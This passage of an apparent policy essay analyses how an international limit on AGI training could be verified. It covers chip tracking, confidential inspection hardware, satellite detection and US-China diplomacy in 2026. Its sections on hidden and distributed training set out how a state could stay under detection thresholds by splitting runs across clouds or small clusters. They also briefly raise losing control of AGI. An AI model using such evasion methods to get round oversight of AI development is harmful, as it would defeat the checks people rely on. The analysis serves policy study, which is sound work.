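Employees may know more than inspectors about what the computers are doing. The published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254, according to Baker and colleagues. A government running a forbidden project would have to keep a comparable group quiet, or manage with fewer people. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so they could start quickly. It is hard to say how well they would work against a state that picks loyal staff and watches them closely. They may also become less useful as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people would know about the project.

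### What exists and what needs years of work

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long the main tools would take to put in place. They assumed strong political support and an opponent with the resources of a major state.

| Tool | What it would do | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | Record who owns each chip and where it is | Under 1 year |
| Physical inspection | Count chips and check their identities | Under 1 year |
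| Joint monitoring of entrances | Stop people from secretly removing chips | Under 2 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | Reveal interference | 1–5 years |
| Remote location checks | Confirm roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Monitor or restrict what the chip does | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and fit |
| AI chips with equivalent security built in | The same, without an added device | 3–5 years |

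The tools that would be ready soonest mostly show where chips are. Tools that show what the chips are doing generally need more development, as well as a site with computers that both sides trust to rerun declared work. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for technology, so a government willing to admit inspectors would not have to wait for better chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technical layers, and expect that a determined state could evade them until there is substantial progress.

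These views are compatible if the agreement is simple enough. Inspectors could enforce a ban on large training runs with today's tools, at least on known chips, by restricting connections and switching off whatever they could not verify. A milder licensing regime would be harder to check because it would allow some large runs, and inspectors would have to establish what data and methods each one used.

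### Can inspectors check without learning secrets?

A company's model weights and code may be worth billions, and a rival that copied them could skip much of the work. Scher and Thiergart think governments may eventually guard weights and code as closely as they guard the locations of nuclear weapons. Monitoring equipment is also a risk, because a sensor could contain a hidden transmitter. A device that disables chips when they break the rules could also let a rival disable them in a crisis.

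The usual remedy is to have a computer check the secret data and report only the result to inspectors. In Shavit's version, the operator first hands over hashes of the data, then later brings the data itself to a closed computer cluster that both sides trust. The cluster repeats part of the training and reports whether it matched. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides might trust such a site if the inspecting side supplied and guarded the computers while the inspected side controlled the doors, cables and any radio signals, so that only a short answer could leave.

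*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a working data centre. The proposed device would sit on every cable to the outside world and send inspectors hashes of all the traffic. The operator could monitor the line to the inspectors to confirm that it carried only hashes. Inspectors could later demand the data behind any hash, for examination at a closed site. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random demands would have a 96% chance of exposing it. The device would not stop forbidden training inside the building, but it would make the results harder to get out unnoticed.

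Nobody has built it yet, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration model in a few months. Some related tools are further along. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has piloted confidential safety tests with the developer Anthropic, using security features of existing chips. That is useful experience, but Anthropic was a willing partner. A trial in which American and Chinese engineers tried to break each other's safeguards would be much better evidence.

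### Keeping track of new chips

New chips are easier to track than most dangerous goods because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that produce cutting-edge AI chips.

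Inspectors would start at the factories that make AI chips. Shavit proposes counting the silicon wafers as they leave the factory and tracking them through cutting and packaging. Each holder would be responsible for any that disappear. Each finished chip would be listed in a directory under its own identity number, and its owner would have to report a sale or a breakdown. If a factory refused to cooperate, the other parties could try to cut off its equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, and that this will probably remain true for some years.

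Export controls already use the same bottlenecks. In October 2022 the United States blocked sales of high-performance chips to China, and by 2025 its restrictions covered more than a dozen countries. These controls are only a partial model for a global regime, because an export licence covers a sale, while a registry has to track the chip for the rest of its life. A front company can buy chips legally in one country and smuggle them into another, and the original seller may never find out.

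Existing records of who owns AI chips have large gaps. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central system for tracking the chips. Epoch AI has since linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips it counts to the companies that own them, which leaves more than a fifth without a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest. The remaining gaps matter more if the legal limit is low. Under the strictest draft treaty, a smuggler could exceed the limit of 16 H100s by diverting only a few servers, whereas a regime concerned with clusters of 100,000 could tolerate some diversion.

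Remote location checks could help inspectors keep track of chips after they are sold. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than about 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key. The H100 already contains such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt it would be secure against a capable government. They think engineers could fit older chips with a more secure device, but inspectors would have to find the chips first.

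## Could a secret project be found, and for how long?

A government that wanted to cheat would probably keep its declared data centres within the rules and train the forbidden model somewhere else. Inspectors would then have to find AI chips or data centres that they do not know about. Most of the searching would come at the start of an agreement, because the number of hidden chips could not grow if every new chip went into a monitored building from then on.

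Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban would have a reason to stockpile chips before it took effect. A long public negotiation could therefore make a secret project harder to find.

### What investigators can already find

Learning who bought a chip is easier than learning where it is. Epoch AI has linked more than three-quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner, but the facilities it has located hold only 15% of the total. Its researchers used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency should do better. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the untraced chips to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden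 cluster. The true maximum is probably much lower, since a single project would need to have collected nearly all the missing chips to reach that limit.

Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips has nothing distinctive on the outside.

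A test of Joshua Clymer's software for finding data centres in satellite images fits this pattern. The software found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small number, but all of them were well below 10 MW, and the largest had a capacity of 3.2 MW.

Smaller sites are also more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is roughly what 100 H100s need. Inspectors could plausibly visit all the sites above 10 MW, but there are more than 20 times as many above 0.1 MW, and many ordinary businesses also use 0.1 MW.

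Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal. They admit that the 10,000 figure rests on one open study and that little is known about deliberate concealment. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But as chips improve, a building of the same size will hold more computing power, so a site just small enough to miss will become more powerful.

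Some sites would be off limits to inspectors even if everybody knew about them. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres, which would make it hard for an honest government to prove that it was complying.

### What a hidden site could train

At 40% of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, an H100 would do this much in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

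4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

About 320 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. A site with 10,000 chips could do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-5.

A cheat might be willing to wait longer than 90 days. There is a limit to how long is worthwhile, because a slow run is eventually overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest sensible run:

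*T* = 1/(*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ)

The three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates, *T* is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would cut annual growth to 6%, 50% and 3%, which would raise *T* to about two years. A treaty that slowed AI progress would thus make slow secret runs more worthwhile, though it would also give investigators more time to find them.

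| Proposal | Training ban begins (FLOP) | H100s needed in 90 days | H100s needed in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 320 | 40 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 400 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 40,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 40,000 |

Satellites already cannot detect violations of the two lower limits, because a hidden site with 10,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and 10²⁵ in a month. The licences that Miotti and Aguirre propose start at 10²⁵, so they would have the same problem. Their bans would be harder to break in secret, because doing so quickly would take hundreds of thousands of chips. But a slower project would need only 40,000, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that many going undetected.

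The strict limit still has some use. Because it is below the 2025 frontier, a secret project could exceed it several times over and still have a model no better than the best models of 2025. But inspectors would depend almost entirely on chip records and informants to enforce it.

### How quickly the limits weaken

Frontier training runs are becoming larger and easier to see. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, says the compute needed for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth at about fivefold a year for the largest models.

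But better algorithms are a bigger problem for a regime meant to hold AI at a certain level, because they keep lowering the compute needed to reach it. Suppose a regime bans an ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach today. In 90 days, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would fall short of that by a factor of about 32. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the site could reach the banned ability after ln 32/ln *r* years. A site with 100,000 chips would start out short by a factor of only 3.2.

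| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 100,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 years | 20 months |
| 3-fold | 3 years | 13 months |
| 6-fold | 2 years | 8 months |
| 60-fold | 10 months | 3 months |

All of these rates fall within published estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of roughly two- to sixfold a year, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At the higher rates, there would be almost no time to negotiate a treaty, let alone enforce one.

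The range is so wide because researchers can't measure algorithmic progress directly. They compare models that differ in several ways at once, and a few unusual models can change the answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated how much models improved each year at a fixed amount of compute, and got results from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale of ability, with a median of about 0.4. It also warns that careless use of its method could produce an estimate of a 5¹²-fold improvement in a year, which is more than 200 million-fold.

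There is also some evidence that a cap on compute would itself slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains came from developers using more compute, because some new methods help large runs far more than small ones. It extrapolates that two such changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, namely the switch to transformers from an older design and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If so, a hidden project with few chips would benefit less from new algorithms than the usual figures imply. That is a good reason to doubt that the fastest rates in the table apply to small sites. It is less reassuring about methods that developers have already tested at large scale, since a secret project could copy them.

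### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also use many small sites instead of one large one. The chips normally need very fast connections, but newer methods let groups of them work separately for longer and exchange less data, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already used these methods to train models of up to 10 billion weights across continents.

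*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes a related problem called compute structuring. A developer divides a large training run among several cloud companies, much as a money launderer splits a large deposit into small ones that banks do not have to report. Each company sees just its own part, so regulators would find the whole run only if the companies shared information.

Rahman's simulation suggests that a determined developer could exceed all the existing and proposed training limits examined, up to 10²⁶ FLOP, by using clusters too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. Spreading training across small clusters also becomes less efficient as the run grows. Rahman estimates that a 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model only as good as one from a well-designed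 run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre.

The result for 10²⁴ FLOP is easier to believe than the one for 10²⁶. The largest published run of the kind that Rahman models used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. For the larger cases, Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training in parallel to runs with up to 250 times as many, and assumes that the developer has enough good training data. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures above 10²⁶ very uncertain.

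*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a scholar, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would require controlling computing in general. The paper calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and accepts that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

For now, a large training run needs specialised chips from a few factories, and a run spread across many sites needs more of them than a run at one site. Mueller's argument would be decisive if any computer could be used instead. Scher and Thiergart recommended tracking chips rather than relying on detecting secret data centres, partly because many sites can act as one. Rahman similarly finds that the most effective measures are chip registries, whistleblowing, ordinary police and intelligence work, and limits on both the memory and the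 speed of unregistered clusters. Limiting internet speeds or monitoring internet traffic would probably fail.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* goes further, concluding that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret. MIRI published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and Rahman works there too, so both have an interest in showing that the gap can be closed. Nobody has yet tested the combination against a real opponent.

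### Gains after training

A developer can improve a finished model by training it further, which usually takes much less compute than the original training. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits such training to 10²³ FLOP, but it allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. A cluster of that size, running at 40% of full speed, would reach the limit in about six months. The limit would therefore be hard to enforce even if inspectors knew about every cluster large enough to require registration.

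Models can also do better if they use more compute on each answer, as current "reasoning" models do. Barnett notes that this might make a model dangerous even if it was trained legally, in which case inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. If the extra compute had to be very large, only big clusters could supply it, and those would already be monitored, but it is unclear how long that would remain true.

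The search becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett says that a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Monitoring that can only detect clusters of 10,000 chips or more is therefore useful for stopping a model from being built, but doesn't help find a copy that somebody has kept.

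### Informants, spies and limits on research

Since satellites cannot see small sites, a strict regime would rely heavily on people. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could reveal hidden data centres and violations at known ones, but they say it is unclear how effective either would be. Intelligence agencies can search without the host country's permission, but other countries may be unable to check their claims, which matters if those claims are meant to justify sanctions or an attack.

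Watching researchers could also help expose a secret project. Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit the best researchers without anyone noticing, because so few people can advance the frontier. This monitoring would fail if researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate, or if governments kept inspectors out of classified programmes.

Limits on research could delay a secret project by years if they worked. Rahman assumes that under a strict treaty, software would still improve by 50% a year through leaks and permitted work. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would come within reach of 10,000 hidden chips after about eight and a half years, compared with three years if software improved threefold a year, as it has historically. The 50% is a guess, and nobody has tried to suppress progress in a field this commercially valuable. But the calculation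 shows why Barnett doubts that a regime could restrain AI for more than a few months without some restrictions on research.

### Would the risk of discovery be enough?

Inspectors do not have to find every secret project if the chance of being caught is high enough to deter cheating, and that chance grows the longer a project runs. If a project had a 5% chance of discovery each month, the chance that it had been found would be 14% after three months, 46% after a year and 71% after two years. A project could finish sooner by using more chips, but that would mean more purchases, buildings and people who might talk.

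This trade-off is a real obstacle to a project that needs 40,000 chips for two years, but it hardly affects one that needs 320 chips for 90 days. The 5% is also only an illustration. No one has measured the true rate, which could be far lower for a small military project with carefully chosen staff.

The type of regime also matters. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, is a verified deal between the United States and China under which monitored AI projects would keep growing. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the group's estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. If one project held the other 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips, and all of them were H100s, those 300,000 chips could do nearly 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a commenter gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents as the median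 estimate for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection. That estimate is for a scenario set in later years, with many more chips in the world.

These are large amounts, but supporters of Plan A do not think they would be decisive. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The plan relies on adding chips and tightly limits new algorithms because algorithms, unlike chips, can leak to a secret project.

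A halt would leave no open projects to stay ahead of a secret one. Scher and colleagues accept that the danger then comes from the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of all chips. The same inspectors could therefore be good enough for Plan A but not for a halt that lasts decades.

Imperfect detection also causes problems when nobody is cheating. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States to each assume the other is hiding chips. They acknowledge that leaders might eventually have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Inspectors would ease that suspicion far more by ruling out a hidden site of 100,000 chips than by merely failing to find one.

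The risk of discovery would probably deter most governments today from breaking a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, because few could gather the chips secretly. It probably wouldn't deter them from breaking a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP unless chip records were nearly complete. How long the 10²⁷ ban would remain enforceable depends on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. Barnett adds that there may be no warning when it is too late, because nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, and a published algorithm is almost impossible to withdraw.

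Barnett therefore recommends that governments start locating chips now, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. Governments could take these steps without committing to a halt, and doing so would be easier before millions more chips are sold.

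## Would the United States and China agree?

The United States and China lead the development of frontier AI, so a limit on AGI would achieve little without both. Nobody can force either country to admit inspectors, so each would have to believe, for as long as the agreement lasted, that it was better off inside it than outside.

### When would cheating pay?

A simple model of deterrence compares what a government could gain by cheating with what it could lose. Let *p* be the chance that the other parties catch it, *s* the penalty if they do, and *g* the gain if they don't. Complying is the better choice when

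*p* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *g*

This is the same as *p* > *g*/(*g* + *s*). If the gain *g* is 10 and the penalty *s* is 30, the chance of being caught, *p*, has to exceed 10/40, or 25%. When the gain and the penalty are equal, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, the threshold is 50%.

The formula assumes that catching a cheat also stops the project. If the other parties only impose sanctions and the project continues, the cheat still keeps the gain, and complying is better only when *p* × *s* > *g*.

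| Gain from cheating | Penalty | Chance of detection needed if it stops the project | Chance needed if the project continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 11% |
| 10 | 30 | 25% | 33% |
| 100 | 30 | 77% | No chance is high enough |
| 1,000 | 30 | 97% | No chance is high enough |

The units are arbitrary, but the pattern shows why belief in a decisive strategic advantage is so damaging to an agreement. Sanctions will not deter a government that expects AGI to bring it world dominance. An agreement would work only if inspectors were almost infallible and someone halted the project before it finished.

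Believing that AGI could cause a catastrophe has the opposite effect and weakens the incentive to cheat. Suppose a government thinks its secret project has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would cost it 45. The expected gain from an undetected project falls from 10 to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 45 = 4.5, and with a penalty of 30, a detection chance of about 13% is enough to deter it. If the disaster would cost 90, the expected gain is zero, and the government has no reason to cheat even without inspectors.

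However, that calculation assumes that nobody else is building AGI. A government that thinks its rival will build AGI anyway expects to face the danger whatever it does.

### Can a shared disaster fail to deter?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar Tan (2026) argues that in such a race the size of the disaster does not affect the decision to race. In Tan's model, two players choose when to deploy AGI while its value changes unpredictably, but a one-off choice with invented numbers can illustrate the idea.

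Suppose the first country to deploy AGI wins 100 and the other gets nothing. Whoever goes first, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each country 1,000. The country that goes first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. The country that comes second can expect −200, because it suffers the same disaster without a chance of the prize. Going first is better by 80. If the disaster were ten times worse, the two results would be −1,920 and −2,000, and going first would still be better by 80. In symbols, with *q* as the chance of disaster, *D* its cost, *V* the winner's prize and *S* the loser's share:

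[(1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*] − [(1 − *q*)*S* − *qD*] = (1 − *q*)(*V* − *S*)

The size of the disaster, *D*, does not change the incentive to deploy AGI first, because it cancels out. A larger disaster therefore expands what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which countries deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. With *D* at 1,000, deploying first has a negative expected value whenever the prize is below 250, and with *D* at 10,000, whenever the prize is below 2,500. Tan concludes that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, will not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

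If that is right, it is bad news for anyone who hopes an accident will lead governments to negotiate. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful.

The most important is that the rival will race regardless. Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. According to Tan, their model applies before a race begins, when each side can still choose whether to cooperate, whereas in Tan's the other side's acceleration is the default. The invented numbers above give the following results for a country that holds back or races, if two racing countries are equally likely to finish first:

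| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −200 |
| Race | −120 | −160 |

This is an assurance game, in which each country does best by matching its rival. A country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival will too. If the loss from a disaster were 10,000 instead of 1,000, that figure would fall to about 2%. A worse disaster is therefore a stronger reason for restraint unless each side is certain that the other will race, and an agreement could remove that certainty.

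Tan also assumes that the second country faces the same chance of disaster whatever it does. This is hard to reconcile with Tan's view that competition leads developers to cut back on safety. Suppose that a rushed deployment has a 30% chance of disaster and an unhurried one 20%. A country in an even race then has an expected payoff of −265, while one that drops out has an expected payoff of −200 if its rival slows down, so dropping out would be better in that case.

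The model also sets the loser's payoff near zero, which assumes the total dominance that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. If the loser could expect 60 compared with the winner's 100, the advantage of going first in the example would shrink from 80 to 32.

A warning shot could also change the estimated probability of disaster, and that change would not cancel out. At a 20% chance of disaster, going first is worth 80 more than coming second, but at 90% it is worth only 10 more, which might not cover the cost of development. An accident would have more effect if it persuaded both governments that nobody could control the technology. If it looked like one company's carelessness, each government might simply decide to be more careful than that company.

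Tan's remedies point to another weakness in the claim about warning shots. A cost that falls only on the country that deploys does not cancel out of its decision, so Tan proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the damage. In a two-country race, the liability would have to reach 2*D*, the disaster's total cost to both. Angry voters can also impose a cost on one side only, because a president who might lose office for racing has a reason to stop that a rival leader does not share. Public alarm could work this way even if fear of the disaster itself did not, though it would put more pressure on an elected government than on China's.

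The other remedy is for the winner to share the prize with the loser. This would also help in the last stage of a race. According to Tan, checks on research become less stable then because one side may be close enough to finish before anyone can respond. But a winner with total dominance could break its promise to share. Both remedies need an authority that can make a great power keep its promises, so they would work better as terms of an agreement than as substitutes for one.

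### Is winning worth it?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attack the case for racing more directly. They identify four assumptions behind it: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it brings a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or probably will. Even if all four hold, they argue, racing is a mistake because winning is dangerous. The winner might lose control of the AGI, a faction at home might seize it, or people might gradually hand so much over to AI that they could no longer take it back. Some of these dangers would last long after the race was over.

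Writing in 2025, they also denied that a race to AGI had begun. By their definition, a country is racing only if its main reason for developing frontier AI is to reach AGI before others, so building data centres for profit does not count. The definition matters because a country that mistakes its rival's commercial investment for racing may start a race in response.

Their argument and Tan's conflict less than they seem to, because in both, two countries that race end up worse off than two that hold back. They differ over whether a government can affect what its rival does. Neither paper can settle that question by logic, and what the American and Chinese governments say and do is better evidence.

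### Deterrence without an agreement

A third view is that rivals could restrain each other without signing an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert means or cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. The paper argues that the great powers are already in this position because large AI projects are so easy to attack.

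Sabotage deals with a problem that sanctions cannot, because it takes away the gain instead of adding a penalty. It also needs no treaty, and each side can rely on its own spies. But the attacker has to find the project in time, and outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites with tens of thousands of chips. It is also unclear what counts as a bid for dominance when companies on both sides openly train larger models every year. A government could therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence might help, but they also list preventive war among the dangers of a race.

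The threat of sabotage would be safer if both sides had agreed on what would trigger it, such as exceeding the numerical limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Deterrence would then support an agreement instead of replacing one.

### How each government describes the race

Both governments talk about AI as something to win. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's government, in its latest five-year plan, tells the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", according to an analysis on the military-affairs site War on the Rocks (2026).

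In September 2026, the heads of three leading American AI companies called for slower development or backed the idea. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded within two days, saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as reported in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of trying to hold back Chinese AI. On the day of Guo's remarks, Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world "a hoax" and said that critics might be helping China, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

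Each side therefore suspects that a slowdown would help the other. The United States would give up its lead, while China might be stuck in second place permanently. Both governments could remain suspicious even if they came to believe in the danger.

China's internet regulator issued an updated AI safety framework in September, which Mint says stresses the need to watch for progress that outruns people's ability to control it. The American position has varied. Trump has declared that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Yet at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November, he called AI "almost completely good" and added that "we have to watch it". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report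 that Trump said he and Xi both want regulations. Xi has said nothing so definite in his published remarks.

### What they agreed in 2026

The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, held preparatory talks in New York in September. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Trump and Xi then met at the White House on 24 September. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily about superintelligence.

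The Chinese account, which War on the Rocks quotes, was less specific. It said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI must stay under human control. Trump said after the summit the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China objected, but the meeting planned for that week went ahead.

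Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Korea Times had expected this meeting to be the promised November exchange. If it was, the exchange took place. It is not publicly known whether officials also held a separate session to compare testing methods. The presidents' meeting would be a poor substitute for such a session, since they also had trade and Taiwan to discuss.

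The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This looked like the main result of the talks, but VOA reports that no written statement from them included it. Without a text, nobody can say what counts as a major action or how involved a human must be. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

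The two countries already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Extending that principle is useful, but the compliance model predicts that rivals would make this kind of promise first. Most governments want to control their own weapons anyway, so they would gain fairly little by cheating, whereas a promise not to build AGI would require much more of them.

### Why analysts do not call this arms control

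War on the Rocks classifies the dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting what they may build. Arms control restricts weapons or activities and usually includes some way to check compliance. The September agreement contains no such restrictions or checks, so both countries remain free to develop any model they like. It would not change the balance of power between them.

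Even the incident channel is vague. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed how advanced its models were.

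The channel could still be valuable. According to War on the Rocks, the two countries came close to war in the spring of 2026, during American military operations against Iran, because of a false intelligence report that AI had produced. A quick call might prevent such a mistake, as Washington and Moscow hoped when they set up their hotline in 1963. If the two sides develop shared expectations, a sudden departure from them can also be an early warning.

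But confidence-building measures are easy to abandon, and the talks can become an end in themselves. According to War on the Rocks, there is little appetite for anything stronger because cheating on AI limits is hard to detect and governments do not want to reveal what their systems can do or give up military advantages they cannot yet estimate. The agreements of 2026 are therefore weak evidence that either country would accept a limit on AGI. They are better evidence that the two can work together on AI while restricting each other's access to technology, which they would have to keep doing during any longer negotiation.

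### Who would have to approve a treaty?

The 2026 agreements needed no vote in either country. A treaty with binding limits would need one in both, and the American vote would be harder to win. Under the Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 votes if all 100 take part. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so 34 senators from one party could block a treaty that the other party and most of the public supported.

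A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement. Some of these rest on a law passed by simple majorities in both houses of Congress, and others on the president's own powers. The second kind is quicker to make, but a later president can drop it just as quickly. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote in 2016, and Trump has since withdrawn from it twice. A halt to AGI meant to last decades would have to survive several presidents.

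Senate approval would not make an agreement permanent either, since presidents have withdrawn from ratified treaties without asking the Senate. Congress would also have to pass laws to pay for inspectors and make forbidden training runs a crime. An executive agreement would be enough for notifications or trial inspections, but limits on private companies would need broader support from the start, or they could be dropped after the next election.

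In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties. It follows the leadership of the Communist Party, so Xi would almost certainly decide whether China ratified. This makes it easier for China to join, but no independent legislature or court would stop the leadership if it later decided to cheat. American negotiators would therefore have a good reason to ask for more inspections.

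### What could other countries and companies do?

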